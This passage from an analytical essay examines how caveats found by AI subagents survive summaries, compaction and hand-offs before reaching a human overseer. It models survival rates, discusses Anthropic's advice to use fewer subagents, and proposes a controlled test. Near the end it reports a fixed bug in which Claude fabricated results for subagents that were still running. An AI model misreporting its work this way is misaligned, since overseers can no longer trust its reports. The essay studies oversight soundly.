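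The extreme case is a single agent that does everything. The earlier estimate of reading time put the 64 leaf agents' transcripts at 3.2 million tokens. An agent with a context of one million tokens would have to compact its history about three times to do the same work. Something it learned at the start would go through three summaries and then the final reply. If 80 percent of hedges survive each of these four steps, 41 percent of the earliest ones would reach the overseer, the same share as from a depth of three.

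Hedges from later in the job would survive more often because they go through fewer summaries. The average survival rate for the whole job would be about 54 percent. With a 200,000-token context, the agent would have to compact about 15 times, and the average would fall to 24 percent. On these assumptions, a single agent preserves more doubt than three layers if its context is large, but less if its context is small.

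Compaction may do less harm than a hand-off, because the agent that writes the first summary has just read the evidence. This advantage shrinks with each round, as more of the history consists of earlier summaries.

Claude Code users can also make compaction happen sooner by setting a lower threshold for an individual subagent. Anthropic's example is an agent that reads long log files and compacts at 200,000 tokens. This keeps the agent's context small, but a single line in a log can matter, like the warning in the restore log.

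Sometimes the overseer triggers a summary by being away. Since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has summarized conversations of 200,000 tokens or more that the user leaves idle in VS Code or the desktop app. When the user writes again, the agent continues from the summary if the cached copy of the conversation has expired. An overseer might go to lunch before deciding on a migration, then come back and ask how the agents had checked the backups. The orchestrator might answer from the summary, even though no layers had been added between it and the overseer.

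Sessions can also get around the limit by messaging each other. In the desktop app, a Claude Code session can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something, up from 10 before 9 November. A finding that passes through two such sessions goes through more hand-offs, even though each session has the same number of subagent layers below it.

A more useful measure for an overseer would be how many times agents have rewritten a finding since someone last looked at the evidence. Software could estimate this number by adding the hand-offs to the compactions logged in the agents' transcripts. The line about the backups at the approval gate could then read "rewritten four times since the restore log".

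### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic now advises some customers to remove subagents altogether. For many company systems, its *Building agents* (22 October 2026) recommends folding routers, planners and subject specialists into the main agent, which would load instructions and tools when it needs them. Anthropic calls such a set of instructions a skill.

In comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent with skills often produced better results than a design with subagents, and was often faster and less expensive. It also often outperformed a single agent with all its instructions in one long prompt. At one company, a dozen specialist subagents behind a customer-facing agent made it hard to keep a consistent style and slowed the replies.

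Anthropic thinks many companies end up with too many subagents because each team builds its own, so the system mirrors the organization chart. It also describes a common proposal with a classifier at the front, a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate branches for different users, and an orchestrator on top. Reviewers often concluded that one clear prompt, four or five simple tools for fetching data, and firm checks on the output would cover most of what these systems needed to do.

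Subagents still make sense when a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills, when several tasks need to run in parallel in fresh contexts that nobody needs afterwards, and when one agent struggles to choose between its tools or has conflicting instructions. Anthropic also considers subagents effective for verification and for giving different parts of a system different permissions.

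This advice fits the overseer's interest better than a numerical limit because it is based on what each agent contributes. A router or planner adds a layer without gathering any evidence. In the backup example, the two agents between the leaf agent and the orchestrator mostly combined other agents' reports, so they would be removed first. The leaf agents could stay under the second exception, since their checks can run in parallel. A separate verifier could also stay if it read the restore logs instead of the reports. The resulting hierarchy would have a depth of one.

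This evidence is less direct than it appears. Anthropic compared quality, cost and speed, and a system can improve on all three while still leaving doubts out of its replies. The cases also came from companies Anthropic had worked with. Many of these were building agents for customers, and answering a customer's question is probably a shorter task than migrating 40 databases. Anthropic charges by usage, though, so it has no obvious commercial reason to recommend a cheaper design.

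Serious errors can occur even with a single layer of subagents. Anthropic's release notes for 15 July describe a fix to how Claude reports on subagents that are still running. Claude now gives their status and waits for them to finish "instead of fabricating results".

### Testing depth by itself

Comparing a single agent with a system of specialists changes several things at once, including the prompts, the tools and the amount of text each agent reads. The effect of depth is easier to isolate in chains like those of Ghafouri and Ferrara and of Liu, where more hand-offs meant more loss. But a chain has only one agent at each step, so it can't show whether an orchestrator loses more by merging 64 reports at once or by relying on agents that each merge four.

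A direct test would keep the model, the leaf agents and their reports the same, and change only the layers above. Researchers could write 64 reports, plant a warning in one, run the three designs many times with the warning in different places, and count how often the warning appeared in the orchestrator's reply. Supplying finished reports would also save money, because no agent would have to redo the underlying work.

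A small test would be enough if depth matters as much as the constant-fraction model implies. If the true survival rates are 64 and 41 percent, researchers would need about 73 runs of each design for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If most of the loss instead happens at the first hand-off, and the true rates are 48 and 43 percent, they would need about 1,800 runs of each. But an overseer would also have little reason to insist on fewer layers if the difference were that small.
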